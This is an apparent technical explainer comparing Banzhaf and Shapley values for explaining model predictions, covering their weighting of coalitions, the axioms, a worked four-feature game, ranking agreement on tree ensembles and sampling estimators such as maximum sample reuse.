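# Banzhaf values versus Shapley values for explaining model predictions: samples, speed and robustness to noise

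## What do Shapley and Banzhaf values measure in a prediction?

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's prediction by giving each input feature a number for its part in the result. For example, if a bank's model estimates the risk that a loan applicant will default, the applicant's income, age and length of employment each get a number. Shapley values are the best-known feature attributions. They come from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players achieve together, and the SHAP method made them popular in machine learning. Banzhaf values come from the same theory and average the same quantities differently.

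The averaging matters in practice because both values take a lot of computation, so it helps to get a usable answer from fewer runs of the model. Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) argue in *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* that, for decision-tree models, Banzhaf values give essentially the same explanations as Shapley values, are faster to compute and suffer less from numerical error. Judging such claims requires knowing exactly what each value measures and where the two differ.

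### From a prediction to a game

A cooperative game has n players and a value function v that assigns a number to every coalition, or subset S of the players. In an example from Covert and Lee's (2022) university lecture *Shapley values*, the players are a company's employees, and v(S) is the profit the company makes with only the employees in S. When the game is used to explain a prediction, the players are the features, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only the features in S.

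Most models cannot run with inputs missing, however. A network with ten input features needs ten numbers every time, so v(S) depends on a rule for filling the gaps. Karczmarz and colleagues describe three:

- The baseline rule replaces each missing feature with its value in a fixed reference input, for example an average applicant.
- The marginal expectation draws the missing features from the data without regard to the features in S, and averages the model's outputs over many such draws.
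- The conditional expectation also averages, but only over values that fit the features in S. If S contains the applicant's age, the length of employment has to come from people of that age.

Each of these options has problems. The marginal expectation can give the model combinations of features that never occur, such as Covert and Lee's example of a male housewife, and nobody knows what the correct output for them would be. The conditional expectation avoids this, but it needs a probability distribution that analysts rarely have and can only approximate. Researchers still disagree about which to use. Two Shapley explanations of the same prediction can differ because they fill in missing features differently, so a fair comparison of Shapley and Banzhaf values has to use the same v for both.

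Once v is in place, the basic quantity is the marginal contribution of feature i to a coalition S that lacks it:

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$$

This number depends on S, often heavily. If income and tax bracket carry nearly the same information, income adds a lot to a coalition without tax bracket and almost nothing to one that includes it. Feature i has $2^{n-1}$ marginal contributions, one for each coalition without it, and an attribution has to combine them into one number.

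The players can also be training examples instead of features. This is the setting of data valuation, which *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) studies, and v(S) is typically the accuracy of a model trained only on the examples in S. The formulas are the same in both settings, so results on data valuation are relevant to feature attribution. However, computing each v(S) in data valuation requires training a model, while explaining a prediction only requires running one.

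### Two ways of averaging

The Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i^{\text{Shapley}}=\sum_{S\subseteq N,\ i\notin S}\frac{v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

where N is the set of all n features and |S| is the number of features in S. The Banzhaf value is

$$\phi_i^{\text{Banzhaf}}=\sum_{S\subseteq N,\ i\notin S}\frac{v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)}{2^{n-1}}$$

The numerators are identical. Only the denominators differ, and they set the weight of each coalition.

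Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described his value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". This description also fits the Banzhaf value, but the two values use different distributions for the random coalition S. For the Banzhaf value, each of the other n − 1 features is included in S independently with probability 1/2. For the Shapley value, as Datta, Datta and colleagues (2015) explain in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, a size between 0 and n − 1 is drawn first, with every size equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size. Shuffling all the features and taking those that come before i gives the same distribution.

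With 100 features, the Banzhaf value puts nearly all its weight on coalitions of about half the features, because tossing a coin to decide whether to include each of the other 99 nearly always includes between 40 and 60 of them. The Shapley value gives each coalition size the same total weight, from the empty coalition to the coalition that lacks only feature i.

| | Shapley | Banzhaf |
| --- | --- | --- |
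| Weight of one coalition of size s | $\frac{1}{n}\binom{n-1}{s}^{-1}$ | $\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}$ |
| Total weight of all coalitions of size s | $\frac{1}{n}$ | $\binom{n-1}{s}\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}$ |
| n = 100: share on sizes 40 to 60 | 21% | about 96% |
| n = 100: share on sizes 0 to 9 and 90 to 99 | 20% | practically nil (about $6\times10^{-18}$) |

Shapley gives each coalition size the same total weight, so each of the few very small and very large coalitions gets a lot of weight. Banzhaf gives every coalition the same weight, and most coalitions are mid-sized. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) describes Shapley as overemphasizing the extremes and underemphasizing the middle relative to Banzhaf. With 100 features, Banzhaf gives a single coalition of 50 features about eight times the weight that Shapley does. Shapley gives the empty coalition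 a weight of 1/100, while Banzhaf gives it about 10⁻³⁰.

The Shapley value can be described without any order of the features, because the description that picks a coalition size first yields exactly the same value. This weakens an objection from Karczmarz and colleagues, who consider Banzhaf values more natural. They read a Banzhaf value as the expected change in the prediction when one adds the feature, whereas Shapley values bring in order, and they find it hard to see why (man, 40) should differ from (40, man). It is reasonable to ignore order, but the Shapley value does not require it. John Banzhaf, the lawyer for whom the Banzhaf value is named, raised a similar complaint in the 1960s, which Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, attributed to a misunderstanding. The remaining disagreement is about which coalitions ought to count, and the prediction itself does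 not settle it. The model in use always has all n features, and taking that as the guide would lead to leave-one-out, which removes one feature from the full set and ignores every other coalition.

Leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf all belong to one class, the semivalues. A semivalue is a weighted average of marginal contributions in which the weight of a coalition depends only on its size:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{s=0}^{n-1}p_s\sum_{\substack{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}\\|S|=s}}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],\qquad p_s\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{s=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{s}p_s=1$$

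Under the final condition, the weights of all $2^{n-1}$ coalitions add up to 1. The Shapley value has $p_s=\frac{1}{n}\binom{n-1}{s}^{-1}$, the Banzhaf value has $p_s=1/2^{n-1}$ for every $s$, and leave-one-out puts all the weight on $s = n-1$.

Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, proved a simpler description for semivalues that apply consistently to games of every size. A number t between 0 and 1 is drawn from a fixed distribution, and each of the other players then joins the coalition independently with probability t. For a given t, a particular coalition of size s has probability $t^s(1-t)^{n-1-s}$, and averaging over t gives $p_s$. This average is Shapley's weight, $s!\,(n-1-s)!/n!$, if t is uniform on [0, 1], and Banzhaf's weight, $1/2^{n-1}$, if t is always 1/2.

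### The axioms, and what efficiency is for

Game theorists usually justify Shapley and Banzhaf values by the properties they satisfy. The two share three of these properties. Linearity means that if v is a weighted sum of two value functions, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs, so one can explain an ensemble of trees by explaining each tree and averaging the results. Symmetry means that two features receive the same value if they add the same amount to every coalition. Under the dummy axiom, a feature that adds the same constant to every coalition receives that constant as its value (zero, for a feature that never changes anything).

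The fourth axiom, efficiency, requires the attributions to add up to v(all features) − v(none), the difference between the actual prediction and the prediction with no information. The Shapley value is the only semivalue that satisfies it. Dubey, Neyman and Weber derived the semivalues by dropping efficiency from Shapley's axioms and finding which values satisfied the rest. In their version, a monotonicity axiom keeps the weights from going negative by requiring that, if extra players never lower v, no player's value may be below zero.

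The loss of efficiency seems to matter when people use attributions as amounts, but not when they only need to rank features. Karczmarz and colleagues cite the argument that attributions used as amounts should account for the whole prediction, as when an insurer breaks a premium down by customer characteristics. Wang and Jia argue, for data valuation, that many applications use only the ranking and that the total of v often has no monetary meaning anyway. Banzhaf values can also be rescaled to add up to the total. This preserves the ranking if the scaling factor is positive, but the factor depends on v, so the rescaled values no longer satisfy linearity.

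The two values were first developed to answer different questions. Lloyd Shapley published his in 1953 as a general value for cooperative games, and in 1954 he and Martin Shubik applied it to voting. Banzhaf came to the subject through US Supreme Court rulings of the early 1960s that each person's vote should count the same. His 1965 article measured a legislator's power by the number of voting combinations in which that legislator could change the outcome. According to Felsenthal and Machover, the article contains only this raw count. Division by the number of combinations came later, and the British geneticist and psychiatrist Lionel Penrose had anticipated the whole idea in 1946. Dubey and Shapley worked out the mathematics of the index in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (1979), and the journal version of Dubey, Neyman and Weber's paper on semivalues appeared in 1981.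 Felsenthal and Machover see two notions of power in this work. Shapley and Shubik's index measures a voter's expected share of a fixed prize, so the shares must add up to the whole prize. Penrose and Banzhaf measured influence over the outcome, which need not add up to a fixed total.

The first users of the Banzhaf index in machine learning were also interested in influence. Datta and colleagues wanted to measure how often changing one feature changes a classifier's decision. They derived a measure from axioms, found that it coincides with the raw Banzhaf index when every feature has two states and the data cover every combination, and applied it to Google's display advertising. *Banzhaf Random Forests* (2015) uses the index inside the model to select the feature on which a tree node splits, and limits computation by considering only a small random group of features at each node. Kulynych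 and Troncoso (2017), in *Feature importance scores and lossless feature pruning using Banzhaf power indices*, showed that removing any feature with an index of zero changes no classifications. *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (2017) connects a wider family of influence measures to the Banzhaf value.

These early studies differ somewhat from current feature attribution. Kulynych and Troncoso, for example, treat each possible input as a coalition, with a 1 for every feature that is present, and score the classifier as a whole. They also take absolute values, so a feature counts whether it switches the decision on or off. The formulas above keep the sign, so a feature that raises the output in some coalitions and lowers it in others can have a value near zero. The Banzhaf formula in Datta and colleagues' appendix is also scaled differently. It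 divides by $2^n$ instead of $2^{n-1}$, which halves every value but doesn't affect the ranking.

### A game with four features

To illustrate the difference, suppose a model has four features, A, B, C and D, and that v(S) is 0.6 if S contains at least one of A, C and D, plus another 0.24 if S contains B and at least one of C and D. A, C and D are like three signs of the same thing, any one of which is enough, and B is like a detail that helps only alongside C or D. The full prediction is 0.84. The empty coalition and B alone give 0, eight coalitions give 0.6, and the six that combine B with C or D give 0.84.

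For each feature, the other three form eight coalitions: one of size 0, three of size 1, three of size 2 and one of size 3. The table gives the feature's average marginal contribution at each size.

| Feature | Size 0 | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Shapley | Banzhaf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| B | 0 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
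| D | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Sum | | | | | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The size-1 entry for C is 0.28, the average of what C contributes when added to A, B or D alone. C contributes nothing to A or D, because each already secures the 0.6. It contributes 0.84 to B, because it brings the 0.6 and unlocks the 0.24.

The Shapley value is the average of the four size columns, which for A is (0.60 + 0.20 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.20. The Banzhaf value weights the columns 1, 3, 3, 1 and divides by 8, which for A gives (0.60 + 3 × 0.20)/8 = 0.15. A contributes only to small coalitions, and its largest contribution is to the empty one, which has a weight of 1/4 in the Shapley value but only 1/8 in the Banzhaf value. B adds nothing until C or D is present and then always adds 0.24, so the Banzhaf value's extra weight on the middle sizes raises its score. As a result, A has a higher Shapley value than B but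 a lower Banzhaf value.

The Shapley values add up to the full prediction of 0.84, while the Banzhaf values add up to 0.75, leaving 0.09 not assigned to any feature. Banzhaf values can also add up to more than the outcome being explained. In a majority vote among three people, each voter is decisive in half of the combinations of the other two votes, so each has a Banzhaf value of 0.5, and the values sum to 1.5 for an outcome worth 1.

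In place of efficiency, Banzhaf values satisfy 2-efficiency, which means that when two players merge into one, the merged player's value equals the sum of their separate values. Suppose an analyst treats C and D as one feature, always including or removing them together. In the resulting three-feature game, the merged feature has a Banzhaf value of 0.42, the sum of the two separate values. Its Shapley value is also 0.42, but the separate Shapley values added up to 0.48, so merging lowers the pair's Shapley credit by 0.06 even though the model has not changed. This guarantee covers only the merged feature, and the values of the other two features change under both methods. A's Banzhaf value doubles from 0.15 to 0.30 and its Shapley value rises from 0.20 to 0.30, while both of B's values drop to 0.12. Whether 2-efficiency makes up for the missing 0.09 depends on how the values will be used.

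### Why exact values are out of reach, and two kinds of error

The four-feature game took 16 evaluations, one computation of v(S) for each coalition, and the same 16 served all four features. In general, the number is $2^n$. Without prior knowledge of the model, exact attributions require all of these evaluations, because every v(S) enters the formula for every feature with a nonzero weight. If one value is missing, the attributions can't be determined. Kulynych and Troncoso computed exact indices for a small neural network on a heart-imaging dataset with 22 binary features, which gives about 4.2 million coalitions. They chose the dataset because it was small enough. Covert and Lee put the practical limit at around 20 features. With 100 features and a million evaluations per second, the computation would take about 40 quadrillion years. Each evaluation may also take hundreds of runs of the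 model to average out the missing features.

Some models, most importantly decision trees, have a structure that lets an algorithm compute exact values efficiently. *Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) tests approximate methods against the exact Banzhaf values of tree models. For other models, including neural networks, the analyst makes the computation feasible by evaluating a limited number m of coalitions and estimating the rest. An algorithm that does this is called an estimator, and its results can be wrong for two separate reasons.

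Sampling error arises because the estimator uses only some of the coalitions. To estimate the Banzhaf value of A in the game above, one could draw coalitions of B, C and D at random and average A's marginal contributions. Each draw gives 0.6 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. With four independent draws, there is a 32% chance that all four are zero and A appears useless, even though every v(S) is correct. More draws shrink the error, and evaluating all the coalitions removes it.

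Evaluation noise is an error in v(S) itself. Suppose all 16 coalitions are evaluated, so there is no sampling error, but the computation for {C} returns 0.55 instead of 0.60. The Shapley value of C is then 0.2275 instead of 0.24, and its Banzhaf value is about 0.204 instead of 0.21. The Shapley value changes more because the error enters through C's contribution to the empty coalition, which Shapley weights more heavily. The same error makes A appear to add 0.05 to {C}, which raises A's Banzhaf value by about 0.006 but its Shapley value by only about 0.004. The effect of noise in v on the attributions therefore depends on the weights and on the sizes of the coalitions where the noise occurs.

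A fixed model with a fixed baseline and deterministic outputs has no evaluation noise. Noise appears when v(S) is an average over randomly drawn replacement values, when the model's outputs are random, or when computing v(S) involves training. Wang and Jia study the noise from training. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, processes the data in random batches, so two runs on the same examples give models with different accuracies. One could define v(S) as the average accuracy over many runs, but estimating it would take several runs per coalition. If the total number of runs is fixed, repeating runs on the same coalitions leaves fewer for new ones.

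## Do the two values pick out the same features?

Banzhaf values can replace Shapley values only where the two agree on which features matter, no matter how fast to compute or stable Banzhaf values are. The two differ slightly in the four-feature game, where Shapley values rank A above B and Banzhaf values reverse that order. Whether the rankings differ in practice depends on how a model's features interact.

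### When the order can change

Take two features i and j, and a coalition S of size s that contains neither. S enters the value of i twice: once when i joins S, with weight $p_s$, and once when i joins S and j together, with weight $p_{s+1}$. The same is true for j. Subtracting one value from the other cancels v(S) and v(S with both), which leaves $(p_s+p_{s+1})\,[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})]$. Wang and Jia group these terms by coalition size. If $\Delta_s$ is the average of $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})$ over all such coalitions of size s, then

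$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\sum_{s=0}^{n-2}c_s\,\Delta_s,\qquad c_s=\binom{n-2}{s}(p_s+p_{s+1})$$

The weights $c_s$ add up to 1 for every semivalue, so the gap between two features is always an average of their differences by size. Inserting the two sets of weights gives

$$c_s^{\text{Shapley}}=\frac{1}{n-1},\qquad c_s^{\text{Banzhaf}}=\binom{n-2}{s}\frac{1}{2^{n-2}}$$

The Shapley value gives equal weight to every size of feature subset, while the Banzhaf value weights the sizes binomially. If adding feature i contributes more on average than adding feature j at every size, i ranks above j under both values and any other semivalue that gives some weight to every size. The two values can order i and j differently only if i contributes more at some sizes and j at others.

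With three features, both values give sizes 0 and 1 a weight of 1/2 each, so the gaps and rankings are identical. With four features, Shapley's weights for sizes 0, 1 and 2 are 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3, and Banzhaf's are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. In the four-feature game, the differences between A and B are 0.60 at size 0 and −0.24 at sizes 1 and 2. The Shapley gap is (0.60 − 0.24 − 0.24)/3 = +0.04 and the Banzhaf gap is 0.15 − 0.12 − 0.06 = −0.03, so the two values rank A and B in opposite orders.

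The disagreement can also be explained by interactions among three or more features. Any value function is a constant plus a sum of pure interactions, each of which adds a fixed amount only when all the features in some set are present. If the set has t features, the Shapley value gives each of them 1/t of that amount, while the Banzhaf value gives each $1/2^{t-1}$, the probability that fair coin tosses include all the others. These shares are equal for one or two features, but they are 1/3 and 1/4 for three, 1/4 and 1/8 for four, and 1/10 and 1/512 for ten.

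A model whose features interact only in pairs has identical Shapley and Banzhaf values, however many features it has. In the four-feature game, A, C and D have a three-way interaction of +0.60, and B, C and D have one of −0.24. Switching from Shapley to Banzhaf values lowers A's value by a twelfth of 0.60, or 0.05, and raises B's by a twelfth of 0.24, or 0.02. As a result, A goes from 0.04 above B to 0.03 below it.

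### Agreement on tree models

Karczmarz and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the two values rank features in the same order in tree ensembles. Where a tree splits on a missing feature, their v(S) averages the results from both branches, weighted by the share of training examples that went each way. Under this rule, only features on the same path from root to leaf can interact, so the two values have little room to differ in shallow trees and are identical in trees of depth two.

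The datasets cover Boston house prices (506 rows), the American health survey NHANES (8,023), customers' interest in health insurance (304,887) and flight delays (about 1.5 million). On each, the researchers trained a gradient-boosted ensemble, in which many small trees correct one another's errors, and a single deeper tree. For each prediction, they counted how many swaps between any two features were needed to turn the Shapley order of the top features into the Banzhaf order, and they averaged the counts.

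| Model | Columns in dataset | Maximum depth | Swaps, top 3 | Swaps, top 10 | Swaps, top 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NHANES, boosted | 79 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 1.53 |
| Health insurance, boosted | 14 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.73 | – |
| Boston, boosted | 13 | 6 | 0.02 | 1.05 | – |
| Flights, boosted | 647 | 10 | 0.23 | 3.08 | 8.63 |
| Boston, single tree | 13 | 10 | 0.08 | 1.73 | – |
| NHANES, single tree | 79 | 40 | 0.33 | 4.33 | 11.62 |
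| Flights, single tree | 647 | 100 | 0.84 | 6.39 | 14.11 |
| Health insurance, single tree | 14 | 60 | 1.10 | 6.79 | – |

For three of the four boosted models, the Banzhaf and Shapley top tens differ by about one swap or less, and the top three features are nearly always the same. For the boosted flights model, the top tens differ by three swaps. For comparison, two random orders of the same ten features differ by about 7.1 swaps on average. The deep single trees come close to that average, although their top tens can also contain different features, which adds swaps.

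The researchers also ranked features by their total absolute attributions over the whole dataset. The top 20 came out in the same order under both values for the boosted Boston, NHANES and health insurance models. This is limited evidence of agreement, because two of these datasets have only 13 and 14 columns, and totals can hide disagreements about single predictions. For the single NHANES tree, the dataset-wide charts look the same under both values, even though the top tens for individual predictions are more than four swaps apart.

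For each model, Karczmarz and colleagues examined the prediction on which the two values differed most. With small trees, the top features kept essentially the same order even for that prediction. With large trees the differences were major, and in the health insurance tree even the largest attribution changed. The researchers attribute these differences to rounding errors in the Shapley computation, and two implementations of the Shapley value gave clearly different results for one prediction of that tree. But deep trees also allow interactions among many features, where the exact values differ too, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) has since provided a numerically stable Shapley algorithm for trees that would make it possible to separate them.

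The hypothesis does not always hold, because with a fixed baseline a tree of depth four can compute the four-feature game exactly. It holds up well as a rule of thumb for boosted ensembles of shallow trees. The later *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) adopts this milder version, citing earlier research for the statement that Banzhaf values often rank features much as Shapley values do.

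The choice of v can affect feature rankings far more than the choice between Shapley and Banzhaf weights. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) compares rankings by rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts agreement at the top most heavily. The overlap between its Shapley-based and Banzhaf-based scores is 0.97 on both the Openstack and Qt datasets, while the overlap between its Shapley-based score and ordinary SHAP averages only 0.10 and 0.13, respectively.

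### A theorem for monotone functions

Karczmarz and colleagues prove exact agreement in one idealised case. Every feature is 0 or 1, all $2^n$ inputs are equally common, and v(S) averages the missing features over the data. The model f is monotone: switching a given feature from 0 to 1 may raise the output or lower it, but never does one for some inputs and the other for others. Then the total absolute attribution of feature i over all inputs is

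$$\sum_x|\phi_i(x)|=\frac12\sum_x\big|f(x)-f(x^{\neg i})\big|$$

where $x^{\neg i}$ is the input x with feature i flipped. The coalition weights do not appear on the right, so Shapley, Banzhaf and every other semivalue give the same totals.

The proof starts from the marginal contribution of i to S, which in such data equals half the average effect of flipping i over all inputs that match x on S and on i. Monotonicity gives all these effects the same sign, so the absolute value of their average equals the average of their absolute values. Summing over every x then counts each input equally often, whichever S is used, so the weights on the different S do not affect the result.

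Real data rarely meet these conditions. When features correlate, as age and length of employment do, some combinations are more common than others, so the counts are no longer even. Monotonicity fails when a feature helps in one context and hurts in another.

The theorem also doesn't cover single predictions. If we treat the four-feature game as a model over 16 equally common inputs, A's absolute attribution averages 0.075 and B's averages 0.09 under both values. But for the input with all four features present, A's Shapley value is 0.025 and its Banzhaf value is about 0.019. The theorem is therefore more reassuring to an auditor checking which features a model relies on overall than to an applicant asking why the bank turned her down.

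### What is lost without efficiency

Even where the order is the same, the amounts can differ, because Banzhaf values lack efficiency, meaning they need not add up to the prediction. The size of the gap depends on the interactions. When t features have an effect only jointly, their Banzhaf values add up to $t/2^{t-1}$ of that effect, which is all of it for one or two features, three quarters for three, half for four and about 2% for ten. In the four-feature game, the three-way interactions total 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36, and the missing 0.09 is a quarter of that.

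The Banzhaf values can also add up to too much, as in the majority vote among three people. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives a game with three features in which v is 0 for the empty coalition, for the first feature alone and for all three together, and 1 otherwise. The Banzhaf values are −0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to 0.25, although the full prediction is no higher than the prediction without any information. The Shapley values are −1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which add up to zero. Both values rank the features in the same order, as they must with three features. But if an insurer used the Banzhaf values to itemise a premium, the items would add up to a surcharge of 0.25 that the customer was not charged.

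Wang and Jia argue that ranking training data doesn't require efficiency, the property that the values sum to a set total, and the same argument applies to ranking features. Kwon and Zou (2022) point out in *WeightedSHAP* that multiplying all Shapley values by the same positive constant breaks efficiency but doesn't change their order.

The argument is sound, but it does not establish that the Banzhaf ranking is as good as the Shapley ranking. Efficiency fixes the scale of the attributions, but among semivalues it also forces equal weighting of coalition sizes. A different weighting can change the order of the features, as it does for A and B. An analyst who drops efficiency has many semivalues to choose from and needs some other reason to choose Banzhaf.

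Efficiency does not guarantee a useful explanation either. In another game from Naudot and colleagues, v is 1 when some but not all of three features are present, and 0 otherwise. Each feature raises v by 1 when added to the empty coalition and lowers it by 1 when it completes the set, so all three Banzhaf values are zero. The Shapley values are also zero, because the three features are interchangeable and their values must sum to zero. Naudot and colleagues prove that neither method can give all zeros if adding features never lowers v and v is not zero throughout.

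### Which coalitions are informative?

Kwon and Zou object to how Shapley values weight all coalition sizes equally, because some sizes may be more informative than others. They test rankings by revealing features to the model one at a time, most important first, and adding up how far each partial prediction is from the prediction made with all features. A lower total means the model gets close to that prediction with fewer features.

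The first case is a linear model with correlated, normally distributed features. With two features, Shapley values rank the less informative one first for a noticeable share of inputs, and this share grows with the correlation. Banzhaf values produce the same wrong rankings because they equal Shapley values when there are only two features.

With 100 features and a correlation of 0.6, the Shapley ranking scores 1.65. Leave-one-out, which uses only the largest coalition, does better at 1.49, but it has the largest estimation error, 9.23 compared with 6.16 for Shapley. Banzhaf values give almost no weight to the most informative coalition in this example, so the example doesn't support using them.

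Kwon and Zou's remedy, WeightedSHAP, tries 13 weightings of coalition sizes, including Shapley and leave-one-out, and keeps the one that scores best on a measure the user chooses. In the example with 100 features, it scores 0.77, with an estimation error of 7.90. Because Shapley is one of the candidates, WeightedSHAP cannot score worse than Shapley on the chosen measure, so results on other measures are more informative. On a fraud-detection dataset, the classifier reaches an AUC of 0.995 (1 means perfect separation of fraud from non-fraud) with the top 14 features by WeightedSHAP, a level it does not reach with the Shapley ranking.

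In data valuation, the evidence favours giving the most weight to middle-sized coalitions. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* studies classifiers that label a test point using the training examples closest to it. Examples very far from the test point still receive Shapley values well away from zero, while the Banzhaf values are sparser. This is because even a distant example is among the nearest neighbours in a tiny training set, and Shapley values give tiny sets a lot of weight. Small coalitions are therefore misleading here, but large coalitions are the most informative in Kwon and Zou's linear model, so the best weighting seems to depend on the model.

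Middle-sized coalitions have their own drawback when v(S) is computed by replacing the features outside S with other values, because about half of each input's features then belong to the actual applicant and half to somebody else. Li and colleagues avoid the marginal expectation, citing arguments that such unrealistic inputs make explanations unreliable and open to manipulation.

This affects Banzhaf values more, because their calculation keeps one feature of a given pair and replaces the other 1.5 times as often as the Shapley calculation does. If two of the other features, say age and length of employment, each join the coalition independently with probability t, the chance that one is kept and the other replaced is 2t(1 − t). That chance is 1/2 under Banzhaf, where t is always 1/2, and averages 1/3 under Shapley, where t is uniform between 0 and 1.

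Shapley values can also have this problem. They give more weight than Banzhaf values to nearly full inputs, which resemble the real input, but also to nearly empty ones, which resemble the replacement. This does little harm if the replacement is another row of the data. If it is an artificial baseline, such as an all-black image, the nearly empty inputs can be as unlike the model's training data as the half-masked ones.

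The objection is weaker when the model receives no artificial inputs. The tree rule that follows both branches creates none. Kwon and Zou train a separate network to predict the model's average output from any subset of features, so their results depend on how accurate that network is.

### Tests that add and remove features

Experiments can compare rankings without settling which coalitions ought to count. The insertion score adds features in order of importance and averages v over the steps, so higher is better. The deletion score removes them in the same order and averages v over what remains, so lower is better. Applied to the four-feature game, with ties between C and D broken in favour of C, they give:

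| Ranking | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley: C, D, A, B | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Banzhaf: C, D, B, A | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The Banzhaf ranking does better on insertion because it puts B ahead of A, and once C and D are in, B adds 0.24 while A adds nothing. The Shapley ranking does better on deletion because it removes A before B, and A alone still gives 0.60 after C and D are removed.

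Li and colleagues ran both tests on decision trees for nine datasets, six for classification and three for regression, with 200 inputs per tree. They compared the Banzhaf value with nine Beta Shapley values, which are semivalues that draw the probability t from a Beta distribution. The Shapley value is the case where that distribution is uniform. Within this family, the weighting with the best insertion score often did not have the best deletion score. The table shows the same conflict, so a better result on one of the two scores cannot show that a value ranks features better in general.

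Li and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why no semivalue is best in every case. A semivalue ranks features by their coefficients in the linear function that best approximates v, and the choice of semivalue determines which coalitions that function must fit most closely. Every semivalue reduces the $2^n$ values of v to n numbers, which loses much of the information in v. They prove that with more than three features, there are always two feature sets for which no test based on the attributions is guaranteed to do better than chance at identifying which set raises the prediction more relative to its complement. This result describes the worst case over all possible value functions, so it gives little indication of how often rankings fail on ordinary models.

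The paper's own method, TreeGrad-Ranker, gives up linearity and searches directly for features that raise the prediction when present and lower it when absent. Its first step computes the Banzhaf values, and later steps shift weight towards coalitions that contain promising features. It clearly beat the Shapley, Banzhaf and other semivalue rankings on insertion and was competitive with them on deletion.

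## How many evaluations does it take to find the important features?

For most models, an analyst can't compute either ranking exactly and has to estimate it from m evaluations. The claim that Banzhaf values need fewer evaluations rests largely on one estimator, maximum sample reuse (MSR), which uses every evaluation to estimate every feature's value. MSR is easiest to understand when compared with the two older estimators.

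### Simple Monte Carlo and permutation sampling

Simple Monte Carlo estimates one feature at a time. For feature i, it draws a random coalition S of the other features and computes v(S with i) − v(S). It repeats this r times and averages the differences. *Model Interpretability*, a university lecture (Yu, 2025), gives a form of the procedure that works for any semivalue, since only the distribution of S differs between semivalues.

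Each draw takes two evaluations and helps estimate the value of only one feature, so r draws for each of n features take 2nr evaluations. In the four-feature game, eight evaluations allow only one draw per feature. Some models allow a shortcut, and *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* uses the structure of nearest-neighbour classifiers to get the marginal contributions of all training examples from one sampled coalition.

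Permutation sampling, the standard method for Shapley values, wastes fewer evaluations. It shuffles the features and adds them one by one to an empty coalition. Each change in v is a marginal contribution of the feature just added. If the order is B, A, D, C, then v goes from 0 to 0, 0.60, 0.84 and 0.84, so B gets 0, A gets 0.60, D gets 0.24 and C gets 0. In every order, the contributions add up to the full prediction, here 0.84, because the intermediate values cancel. The estimates therefore satisfy efficiency after a single shuffle, even when they are individually far off.

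A shuffle yields n marginal contributions for about n evaluations, half as many as simple Monte Carlo needs, because the evaluation after adding one feature also serves as the evaluation before adding the next. Wang and Jia trace the method to Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley, who used it in 1960 to evaluate the US Electoral College.

### Maximum sample reuse

MSR starts from a different way of writing the Banzhaf value. The average of a difference is the difference of two averages, so the Banzhaf value of i is the mean of v over all coalitions that contain i, minus the mean of v over all coalitions that don't. To estimate it, MSR draws m coalitions by tossing a coin for every feature, evaluates each coalition once, and computes

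$$\hat\phi_i=\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j:\,i\in S_j}v(S_j)\;-\;\frac{1}{m-m_i}\sum_{j:\,i\notin S_j}v(S_j)$$

where $S_1,\dots,S_m$ are the sampled coalitions, and $m_i$ of them contain i. The formula splits the sample into a group with i and a group without. If either group is empty, the estimate is zero. The next feature uses the same m evaluations, divided differently.

Suppose the coin tosses in the four-feature game produce these eight coalitions:

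| Coalition | {B, C} | {A} | {A, B, D} | {C, D} | {B} | {A, C, D} | {A, B} | {D} |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

For A, the four coalitions that contain it average (0.60 + 0.84 + 0.60 + 0.60)/4 = 0.66, and the other four average (0.84 + 0.60 + 0 + 0.60)/4 = 0.51. The estimate is 0.15, which happens to be exactly right. The other three features come from the same eight numbers:

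| Feature | Mean of v with it | Mean of v without it | MSR estimate | Exact Banzhaf value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.57 | 0.60 | −0.03 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

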